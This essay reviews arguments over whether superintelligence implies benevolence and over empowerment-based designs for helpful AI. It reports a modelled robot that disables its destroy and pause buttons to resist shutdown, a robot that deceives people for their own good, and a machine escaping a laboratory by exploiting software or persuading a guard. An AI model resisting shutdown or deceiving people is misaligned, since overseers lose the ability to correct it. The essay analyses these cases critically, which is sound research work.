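Both defences treat intelligence as skill at reaching given ends. Bostrom uses the word to mean prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Armstrong would prefer the word "efficiency" and keeps "intelligence" only because people are used to it. If the definition doesn't depend on which goals an agent has, a bad goal cannot by itself make the agent less intelligent.

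Bostrom illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he might be very good at planning how to get what he prefers.

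Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. The machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts. Bostrom could also appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if moral beliefs alone could push an agent towards kindness, its desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override them.

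Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from agency. Armstrong mentions András Kornai, whose work on machine morality is based on an argument by Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argues, roughly, that any agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and consistency then requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. The paperclip maker needs electricity and will fight to keep it, but it doesn't have to think anyone has a duty to leave the power on. If it claims no right for itself, it can consistently ignore other people's rights.

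Another approach is to broaden the definition of intelligence. *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (Pearce, 2019) describes a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a godlike ability to take other beings' perspectives. Pearce argues that a mind that felt another creature's pain as vividly as its own would probably want to stop it, though he grants that benevolence and intelligence look independent at first and that a malevolent God is not obviously incoherent. This benevolence would not favour humans in particular. Pearce finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as they do now.

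A mind can understand another's pain without sharing it, however, as a torturer may. If the definition requires only understanding, it doesn't guarantee sympathy. If it requires a mind to share what others feel, sympathy is more likely, but a machine could plan and invent better than any human without meeting the definition. Armstrong's argument about the goal G would still apply to that machine, because it is about what efficient machines can do, whether or not they are called "intelligent".

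### Fox and Shulman's three routes

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether intelligent agents usually become kinder for some other reason. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this might happen. Good behaviour might serve the agent's goals, the agent might acquire a lasting disposition to behave well, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

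Humans often benefit from behaving well. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox helped to write, lists some of the reasons: people expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehaviour. These reasons apply only while the parties have roughly equal power. According to the entry, a machine much more intelligent than humans would not care about the rewards and punishments they could offer.

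Fox also gave a talk on the subject, in which he used people's treatment of horses to show the limits of this kind of benevolence, since horses can't punish a bad owner or organise a strike. Cannon (2010) responded to the talk in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. This is evidence that people can come to care about creatures that have no power over them. But it doesn't show that kindness to animals benefits the people who show it, and most people in the movement presumably felt some sympathy for animals to begin with, which a machine might not.

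Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. If it later became strong enough to ignore its partners, it would still want to keep its word to them.

This is the most promising way for a selfish agent to become reliable, but it has to happen while the agent is still weak enough to need partners, and the partners have to be able to read its goals accurately. They also have to ask for the right promise, because an agent that has promised to deliver steel for ten years can do as it likes after that.

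People who first help others for their own advantage sometimes come to value the good of others for its own sake. The LessWrong entry attributes this idea to Immanuel Kant, but says that such a shift is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful machine, for the same reason that the paperclip maker resists any change to its goal. Bostrom mentions an exception that designers might be able to use, an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate.

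In his talk, Fox also argued that a machine with a simple goal might use up things that people value. A complex goal, he said, might call for any of a vast number of arrangements of the universe's atoms, and humanity could survive in very few of them. This argument assumes that goals are distributed like random arrangements of atoms, but designers usually aim for particular goals, even if they often fail to achieve what they intended.

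Cannon asks whether a machine could succeed at chess, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed everything that makes these pursuits possible, and whether such a self-defeating machine would really be superintelligent. The answer depends on the goal. A machine whose goal is to beat human chess players has a reason to keep some humans alive, though it would not need many, and they would not have to be happy. A machine whose goal is for there to be no cancer could succeed by killing everyone. Cannon hopes that benevolence may emerge in advanced minds, but completely agrees with Fox that people should engineer it rather than wait for it.

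### Waser's argument from the meaning of wisdom

Waser has two separate arguments for thinking that an advanced mind would be good to others. One depends on his definition of wisdom, as the ability to achieve maximal goals, which are as numerous and diverse as possible. It goes as follows:

1. A wise agent tries to achieve maximal goals.
2. Maximal goals include other people's goals.
3. So a wise agent tries to achieve other people's goals.

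The conclusion follows, and both premises are true if we accept Waser's definitions. But the argument includes other people's goals only as part of a very large collection of goals, so it doesn't show that a wise agent would help you in particular, for instance if your house stood in the way of a railway.

The definition also doesn't predict which agents will be wise. The conclusion that highly capable machines will be benevolent requires the further premise that capable machines tend to become wise in Waser's sense. Waser's own description of the paperclip maker, as intelligent but very low in wisdom, is a possible counterexample. He called for people to build an artificial wisdom, which he didn't expect to come with intelligence.

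*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) separates wisdom from intelligence in a similar way. It proposes a separate layer of an AI system to govern the system's optimisation, and considers the objection that this layer would only be more intelligence, with extra computing power and better data. It replies that intelligence means optimising for a given goal, while wisdom means judging whether the goal is worth optimising for. It also cites the orthogonality thesis in support, since the thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom.

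The support from the orthogonality thesis won't persuade anyone who thinks that real intelligence includes questioning one's goals, because they will reject the thesis for the same reason they reject the separation. The distinction is still useful to engineers as a practical warning that a system may pass every test of problem-solving without having evaluated whether it should solve the problem.

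### Waser's argument from advantage

Waser's other argument is that selfishness doesn't work in the long run. He first made it in 2008, in reply to Omohundro, who had warned that machines without explicit goals to the contrary would probably behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. Waser answered that any mind with enough foresight would see that ignoring others works only briefly, until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches," and he cited humans as proof.

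Suppose an agent gains 3 units a year by cooperating with its neighbours. If it robs them, it gains 10 units in the first year but only 1 unit a year after that, because nobody will deal with it. Over ten years, cooperation brings 30 units and robbery 19. In this case, an agent that looks ahead will cooperate even if it cares nothing for its neighbours.

As Waser reports, Fox and Shulman asked in reply what happens if the machine is so powerful that humans can't threaten it. Suppose the agent in the example is strong enough to prevent any retaliation and gains 5 units a year by working alone with what it stole. Robbery now brings 55 units over ten years, while cooperation still brings 30. This agent therefore steals, using the same foresight that led the weaker agent to cooperate. Armstrong observes that a machine skilled at cooperating would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

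In his 2014 paper, Waser claimed that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, citing Scott Page's work on diversity in groups. He argued that this will always eventually make sociability a stronger drive than sociopathy, whether or not anyone can threaten the machine. Suppose a diverse community keeps finding better ways of doing things, so that the agent's gain from cooperating starts at 3 units a year and grows by 10 per cent annually, while its gain from working alone stays at 5. Cooperation then overtakes robbery in the thirteenth year, with a total of about 74 units against 70.

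The answer holds only if the agent cares about what happens after the twelfth year and the community keeps improving faster than the agent can improve by itself. Page's groups of humans, who all have similar limits, are weak evidence about a machine that can think in a thousand ways at once. Even if diversity is as valuable as Waser thinks, the machine could create diverse minds of its own and have every advantage of a varied community without any of the present inhabitants.

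Economists' principle of comparative advantage gives another reason to expect the strong to cooperate with the weak, since both can gain from trade even when one is far better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 circuits or 50 cables, while a person can make 1 circuit or 2 cables. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 circuits for each cable it makes, while she gives up only half a circuit. If it gives her 2 circuits for 2 cables every hour, it saves 2 circuits, and she gets twice as many circuits as she could have made. But if the energy and land that keep her alive could run a second machine that makes 100 circuits an hour, the first machine would gain far more by replacing her than by trading with her.

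Waser conceded that a badly designed mind could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. This is a large concession, because people could die before the machine learned to be benevolent.

He also wrote that what restrains humans is "not our rationality but our “moral sense”". People who reason about morality, he said, often conclude that it is not good for them. Humans are therefore poor evidence that foresight leads to good behaviour, since on his account they behave well largely because evolution gave them feelings that foresight alone would not have supplied. The unalterable emotions he proposed fit this later view better than they fit the 2008 argument. They would include a rule against wanting to be without peers, so that no mind would become strong enough to test whether it still needed the others.

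Even where the argument from advantage succeeds, it shows only that a machine would treat people as trading partners. A machine that needs the cables its neighbours make has a reason to keep those neighbours working, and perhaps healthy, but no reason to care when someone who makes no cables falls ill.

### Dividing ten units

An agent's benevolence can come from the rule it uses to score options. Suppose an agent has ten units of an all-purpose resource to divide with a neighbour, and each unit gives its holder one option. The agent can split the units equally, or keep eight and give away two.

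If an agent scores only its own options, it keeps 8 of the 10 units and leaves 2 for the other party. If it adds up both parties' options, it is indifferent between that split and an equal one, because the total is 10 either way. If it multiplies the two numbers, it splits the units equally, since 5 × 5 is 25 and 8 × 2 is 16.

The rules can also use empowerment or POWER instead of a count of options. If the agent has perfect control and the options have independent values, as in the traveller's workshop, the scores are as follows:

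| What the agent maximises | 5–5 | 8–2 | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own options | 5 | 8 | 8–2 |
| The sum of both people's options | 10 | 10 | Either |
| The product of their options | 25 | 16 | 5–5 |
| The sum of their empowerment | 4.64 bits | 4 bits | 5–5 |
| The sum of their POWER | 1.67 | 1.56 | 5–5 |

Adding empowerment gives the same ranking as multiplying options, because empowerment here is the logarithm of the number of options. Adding POWER also favours equality, because each further option raises POWER by less than the last. A designer who switches from counting options to measuring empowerment therefore makes the agent favour sharing options more evenly, though she may think she has only changed the unit of measurement.

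None of these rules requires more intelligence than the others. An agent that became ten times better at planning would find more units to divide and would divide them by the same rule. In Bostrom's terms, the rule is part of the agent's final goal.

An unequal division can have a higher product than an equal one if it yields a larger total. If dividing unequally raised the total from ten units to twelve, a 9–3 split would score 27, compared with 25 for an equal split of ten. A 10–2 split would score only 20. The product falls to zero if anyone included in it is left with nothing, so maximizing it strongly protects each of them from losing everything.

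The rule gives no such protection to people it doesn't count. Suppose a third person arrives, and the agent can divide the ten units 5–5–0 or 4–3–3. If the rule counts only the first two people, 5–5–0 scores 25 and 4–3–3 scores 12. If it counts all three, 5–5–0 scores 0 and 4–3–3 scores 36. The agent calculates correctly in both cases, and whether the newcomer gets anything depends only on whether the rule counts her.

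Waser's third instruction is for an agent to give equal weight to its own goals and those of others. If the agent adds them up, it is impartial between people but indifferent between a 5–5 split and an 8–2 split. His requirement of diversity would favour the equal split only if two people with five units each had more varied projects than one with eight and one with two. That is often likely, but it could be false if the agent has many hobbies and its neighbour wants only one thing.

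### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI depends on an ambiguity. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post about their article in the journal *Ratio*, sets out the argument as they understand it. One premise, the "Singularity claim", is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that there could be a superintelligence that nobody controls and whose goal conflicts with human existence.

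Müller and Cannon object that the Singularity claim needs general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis, they argue, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to one's goals. An argument that relies on both claims uses "intelligence" in two different senses, so its conclusion does not follow.

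They think the argument fails even if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. If it means general intelligence, a superintelligence might think about its goal of making paperclips and reject it. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would escape human control.

Their doubt about instrumental intelligence is the easier of the two to answer. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that does better than the best human at nearly every task, including research, running companies and motivating employees. Escaping from a laboratory might involve finding a flaw in the software or persuading a guard to open a door. The machine would have to predict what the guard will find moving, but it would not need to feel the same emotion. Critics who think instrumental intelligence is not enough would have to name a step in the escape that requires the machine to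 question its final goals.

Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, concentrates on the other half of the dilemma. He argues that a superintelligence with a final goal that is bad for humanity would usually keep it, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. The ability to reconsider a goal is different from a motive to give it up. A machine could write an excellent essay against making paperclips and then go back to making them, just as many people accept the arguments for eating less meat but eat as much as before.

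Dung also rejects the objection that moral facts are objective and that judging something right necessarily motivates people to do it. He gives tentative reasons to think that the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence built by methods close to today's machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal shapes the system's behavior.

Müller and Lincoln Cannon can still say that this reply makes machines' goals sound more stable and consistent than they may be. Bostrom admits that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Cannon, who responded to Fox's talk, points out that natural minds and even existing programs have competing goals that adjust their behaviour to the situation. If a machine had a strong desire for paperclips and a weak sympathy for people, reflection might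 strengthen either one.

Machines can also change their standards by accident. Waser quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented rules for making discoveries and rated each rule's worth. One rule soon earned nearly the highest possible rating, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. Under a later rule, all rules invented by the machine were terrible and had to be deleted. That rule happened to be among the first Eurisko deleted. Lenat eventually protected part of the program from changes.

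Müller and Cannon are right that a self-modifying machine may not keep the goals it started with. But their objection holds only if goal revision is likely and leads towards human welfare, and neither of Eurisko's rules made the program more benevolent.

Others, such as the economist Bryan Caplan, accept that superintelligence might not be benevolent but see little cause for alarm. Writing on Econlib (2016), Caplan called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He is right that the orthogonality thesis is not enough to predict a disaster. But most people live among others of roughly their own strength, with police and neighbours to restrain them. The argument for AI risk is about a machine that no one can restrain, so the Singularity claim matters at least as much as orthogonality. Caplan also rejects the forecast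 of such a machine.

### Whether intelligence and benevolence tend to go together

Recent criticism of the orthogonality thesis mostly concerns how intelligence and values tend to be related in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In organisms, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

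This is probably true of animals, and it is a good reason not to picture a mind as a neutral planner that could be given any goal. But the values in question are the organism's own, and they can harm others, as a spider's harm flies. Bostrom's thesis is also compatible with evolution linking certain goals to certain abilities, and he himself expects evolved aliens to care about food and offspring. To refute him, the argument would have to show that no process could produce an intelligent machine with a trivial goal. It could reassure people only by showing that the processes engineers use tend to produce kind machines.

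Sumner's trend towards more ethical behaviour raises a similar question. The post that reports his view suggests that he may be extrapolating from human history, and adds that other living things would give a similar result, since single cells once joined to form larger organisms. Its author isn't much reassured by such trends. The example of the cells suggests one reason. They cooperated with almost no intelligence, and cooperation can grow within a group without benefiting outsiders, as when a lion's cells work together to kill a zebra.

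*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports results from a test built on decisions that robots and AI systems face in science fiction. It says these results appear to challenge "the reality of the orthogonality thesis", because systems that approach general intelligence naturally acquire common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. The study also used a language model to sort the reasons for the fictional machines' problematic decisions. Misinterpreted instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent and utilitarian calculation for 14.6 per cent, while lack of common sense accounted for only 3.7 per cent and lack of empathy for 0.5 per cent.

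Better common sense would prevent some accidents, because a machine that understands what people mean by "make some paperclips" is less likely to misread the order. But the paperclip maker could know that people want it to stop and still continue. The sorted reasons are also about stories, whose writers choose whatever failure makes a good plot.

A correlation between capability and good answers wouldn't count against a claim about possibility, but it might count against the more practical worry Tarsney draws from the thesis, that successfully training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or be averse to power. However, developers train language models to give answers that people approve of, and they have become better at this while also making the models more capable. The two would therefore tend to rise together whether or not one produces the other.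 To separate the effects of capability and training, someone would have to compare equally capable systems with and without training in values, and see whether those without it still behaved well when nobody was checking.

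## Benevolence as widening other people's opportunities

If capable machines don't become kind by themselves, anyone who wants a kind machine has to give it a suitable goal. Several researchers, including Heitzig and Potham (2025) in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that the machine should enlarge what people are able to achieve, whatever they turn out to want. Similarly, a host who doesn't know her guest's plans for the weekend can still leave out a key, a map and a bicycle. If the machine's goal were to give people what they want, it would first have to find out what that is. Heitzig and Potham expect this to go wrong because people's goals change, can't be determined from their behaviour, and can't be predicted with certainty.

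### Choices and capabilities

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster turned this idea into what he called an ethical imperative, to act always so as to increase the number of choices. Taken literally, it counts every choice equally, however trivial, so a hotel would follow it better by offering forty kinds of pillow than by building a wheelchair ramp. It also doesn't specify whose choices should increase.

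The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach distinguishes a person's functionings, what she actually is and does, such as being well fed, from her capability, the range of functionings she could achieve. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. An observer who looked only at their functionings would think them equally badly off.

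The same resource can give people very different capabilities. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023), which builds on Sen's work, gives the example of library books, which give a woman the opportunity to read only if she knows the language, can get to the library and lives in a society that lets her borrow from it. A benefactor who wants her to be able to read may therefore do more good by teaching her the language or running a bus than by buying more books.

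### A formal test of benefit

London and Heidari write a person's functionings as b = f(x; s, c), where x is her resources, c her own characteristics, s the conditions of her society and f the way she uses what she has. The set of all the lives she could lead in this way is Q. Two smaller sets matter more:

- Q* contains the lives that keep her above a minimum in every basic capability, such as health, bodily integrity and play.
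- M contains the best available lives by her own considered values. A life belongs to M if no other available life is at least as good by all of those values and better by at least one.

An AI system that affects her must not empty Q*, and it must not remove a life in M without leaving her something at least as good. It gives her a meaningful benefit only if it improves Q* or M, and a weak one if it improves only Q. For most people, a voice-controlled speaker that saves them from reaching for their phone is a weak benefit. Help with planning meals and shopping is a meaningful benefit if her memory is failing and she loves to cook.

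The formula needs a correction because it implies that doing nothing can benefit someone. It counts a set of lives as improved if every life previously available is matched or bettered by one now available, and at least one is bettered. Suppose a woman could live in two ways, both above the minimum, and one is healthier. If nothing changes, both lives are still available and the healthier one is still better than the other, so the formula counts her set of lives as improved.

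It also misses some real benefits. Suppose she rates her career and her family life out of ten, and her best available lives score 8 for career and 4 for family, or the reverse. A new job would add the option of a life that scores 6 for both. London and Heidari say that a new way of pursuing her plans is a benefit if she loses nothing by it, but the formula doesn't count this one, because the new life is worse than each old one in some respect. Both faults disappear if we ask whether she has gained a life that no old one equals or beats in every respect.

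The test also brings back the problem the proposal was meant to avoid, since nobody can work out M without knowing what she values. Q* avoids this problem because its minimums don't depend on her tastes. A machine that knows nothing about the people in a flooded town can still help by finding survivors and planning supply routes. London and Heidari offer their test as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to automate it.

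### Early attempts to build it

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed giving a robot the task of raising a person's empowerment, the information that her actions can carry into her future. *AvE* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, tested such an approach with real users. In one illustration, a robot works out which doors to open so that a person can reach more places. Empowerment takes a lot of computation to calculate, so Du and colleagues used a substitute, which Heitzig and Potham describe as how much a person's final position would vary if she acted at random. The method didn't outperform a helper that knew the person's goal.

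In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded an agent for increasing the number of states that another agent could reach. In three simulated environments, the rewarded agent did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. They reason that predictable keystrokes carry little information into the future, so a programmer who has to type them has little empowerment. They therefore think the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where she has a decision to make.

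To train the assistant, they cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. No one had to rate the suggestions or tell the assistant what the program was for.

In the first test, another language model took the programmer's role on 554 competition problems. With the smallest assistant, based on Llama-3.1-8B, the method more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest rival method. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to work on a problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

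| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People may have liked the assistant only because it interrupted less. The simulations are some evidence against this, because the new method solved more problems than rivals that wrote equally short suggestions. But the two tests used very different thresholds. The assistant learned from continuations with a probability of at least 80 per cent in the simulations, and as low as 6 per cent in the study with people.

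It is also unclear how much the method widens people's options, because the unpredictability of a person's choices sets only an upper limit on their empowerment. For example, it is hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "sum", so the assistant would tend to leave that choice to her, although it doesn't affect what the program can do.

### Goals that people can really reach

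Suppose someone rewires a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor. The passengers still determine where the lift goes, so their empowerment hasn't changed, but anyone who trusts the labels ends up in the wrong place. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring of this kind can reduce a person's chance of reaching any of her goals to zero, while an observer can still learn as much as before about which goal she was pursuing.

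Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by estimating how likely an ordinary person would be to reach each possible goal if she tried, given her habits, her mistakes and what she expects others to do. They then combine these probabilities with an exponent of 2 in the score described earlier, which favours reliable options.

They tested this measure in one small simulated world. A locked door blocked a person's way, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This was an easy case, since opening the door helped with every goal behind it and made nobody worse off. They didn't compare the robot with one that had a different aim.

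Squaring the probabilities can make a robot that doesn't know a person's goals favour some of them. Suppose a student has a 0.6 chance of success if she trains as a nurse and 0.4 if she trains as a pilot. Help that changed these chances to 0.9 and 0.1 would raise her score from 0.52 to 0.82, but would leave her much worse off if she wanted to fly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes this preference for reliability among the axioms from which it derives the measure, and analyses theoretically how a robot using the measure would behave.

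### When help for one person costs another

A manager's scheduling assistant can give her more freedom by reserving every good meeting room, which leaves her colleagues with less. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a simulation. They generated 400 five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander, some boxes and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander walk to target squares, and a new target appears whenever one of them arrives.

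Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to work out her target and help her reach it. The table gives the share of grids in which they found that the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
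| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's target, and others froze her whenever she moved near the user. In one layout, she started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have freed her by accident, so the percentages include both harming her and failing to rescue her.

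In the last two rows, bystanders clearly did better when the assistant aimed at the user's options than when it aimed at the user's goal. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistants that aimed at options rarely froze the bystander because their calculations assumed that the bystander moved at random, so they planned around her. If so, the advantage in the last row may come more from that assumption than from the aim itself.

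They also tried an assistant that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one raised it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her targets. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which gets harder as the number of bystanders grows.

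Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power gives the most weight to whoever has the least. In the rule's simplest form, the robot divides 1 by the number of goals each person can reach, adds the results, and tries to keep the total low. This rule would divide the previous section's ten units equally. If two people can each reach two goals, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Leaving one of them with a single goal would raise her fraction to 1, so the total would stay above 1 however many goals the other person could reach. Heitzig and Potham want the rule to protect a person's last choice in this way.

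The protection weakens as more people benefit. With three people who can each reach two goals, the total is 1.5. Leaving one of them with a single goal and giving the others five each lowers the total to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, so the robot would leave that person with no choice of goal.

Designers can strengthen the protection by raising each fraction to a power ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot then won't take away a person's last choice to benefit k others who start with two goals each, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting her against gains to a thousand people requires a power of about 10, and against gains to the rest of humanity, about 33. With powers that high, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

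Heitzig and Potham also admit that the robot might deceive people for their own good. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch, and each will maintain it only if he believes the other will. A robot could widen both men's options by convincing each that the other is more reliable than he really is. They suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its own model predicts.

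### Someone who wants one thing done

Suppose a man with a broken arm wants his hedge cut before his daughter's wedding. A helper focused on widening his options might give him better shears, a seed catalogue and a place on a pruning course. By London and Heidari's test, these would be weak benefits at best if they didn't help him live the life he wants.

Heitzig and Potham reply that their robot would learn to take orders. People can achieve more when they know how a machine will respond, so the robot can increase their power by committing in advance to do what they ask, such as cutting the hedge when the man tells it to.

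A machine told to cut a hedge might check first, since the person could have misspoken and the hedge would take a long time to grow back. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and isn't in much of a hurry. By their formula, asking him to confirm once raises his chance of getting what he wants, minus a small deduction for delay, from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers this figure slightly, because it takes longer and gives him another chance to make a mistake.

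They also claim that their robot, unlike one that maximised empowerment, wouldn't overwhelm people with choices. That depends on the power to which its designers choose to raise the probabilities. Suppose a diner is 20 times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any particular other dish. If the robot squares the probabilities, then under the formula, the best menu has 19 dishes, and she would get the one she wants only 53 per cent of the time. If it raises them to the fifth power, the best menu has five dishes, and she would get the one she wants 83 per cent of the time.

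They mention a compromise in which the robot starts with no view of a person's goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones as it learns about her. This brings back some of the guesswork that the proposal was meant to avoid. But a wrong guess would do less damage than in a machine that served only the likeliest goal, because the robot would still give the other goals some weight.

### Options that harm the person who has them

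A chainsaw lets its owner do more, but an injury from it could leave him able to do less. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to weigh the power a person gains from a dangerous tool against the risk that he loses power later, and to hand the tool over only if he will most probably not hurt himself. They expect it to be even more reluctant if he could use the tool to hurt others.

Suppose a man can reach four goals, a chainsaw would add a fifth, and an accident with it would leave him with one. A robot that maximised the average number of goals would give him the saw if the chance of an accident was below 25 per cent. A robot that minimised the average of 1 divided by the number of goals would do so only if the chance was below 6.25 per cent. The second rule, which protects the people with least power, thus also makes the robot more cautious about accidents.

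However, both robots count an injury only as a loss of options. They would give no weight to a toothache that didn't stop the man from doing anything, though a friend who cared about him would want it to end.

An adult who knows the risks may also resent a machine that keeps the saw from him. London and Heidari describe a woman so absorbed in conversation that she boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls her off it. They think such paternalism is justified if the helper knows what the woman would choose on reflection, the woman is missing a fact that would change her mind, there is no time to tell her, and the mistake would be worse for her than the interference. The man with the chainsaw isn't missing any such fact, and if he were, the robot could tell him.

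Cigarettes are a different case, because a smoker may want one tonight and also want to quit. London and Heidari separate passing preferences from considered values. On their test, putting a cigarette machine outside the door of someone who wants to quit is at most a weak benefit to her. If the machine made quitting impossible, putting it there would be impermissible, because it would take away a life she values more.

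### Help that leaves people dependent

Suppose a machine drives everyone in a town wherever they want to go, and after twenty years nobody knows how to drive. They have more options than ever until the machine breaks down. London and Heidari point out that when people rely on a system for something essential, any fault in it can do serious harm.

Heitzig and Potham suggest, but haven't tested, making the robot assume a small chance that it will one day start to act at random, or even try to reduce people's power. The robot would then have a reason to teach some of the townspeople to drive.

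Without such a change, dependence can make the robot harder to switch off. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most parameter values in their model, the robot disables the destroy button, because people would lose its help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press either button or would lose too much power while it was paused. People who depend more on the robot lose more power during a pause, which gives it more reason to disable that button too.

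They say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when resisting increases people's total power. But the robot relies on its own estimate of that power, and people may be reaching for the button because they have noticed the estimate is wrong.

Teaching is an obvious way to help people without making them dependent, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a test of whether AI assistants support it. A simulated user, usually a student, asks for help understanding a topic such as overfitting in linear regression, but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant scores well if it supplies useful background and leaves the user to work out the rest. The test therefore measures whether assistants respect a wish to learn, but not how they treat someone who only wants the answer. Insisting on teaching that person might leave them able to do more, but it would override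 their request.
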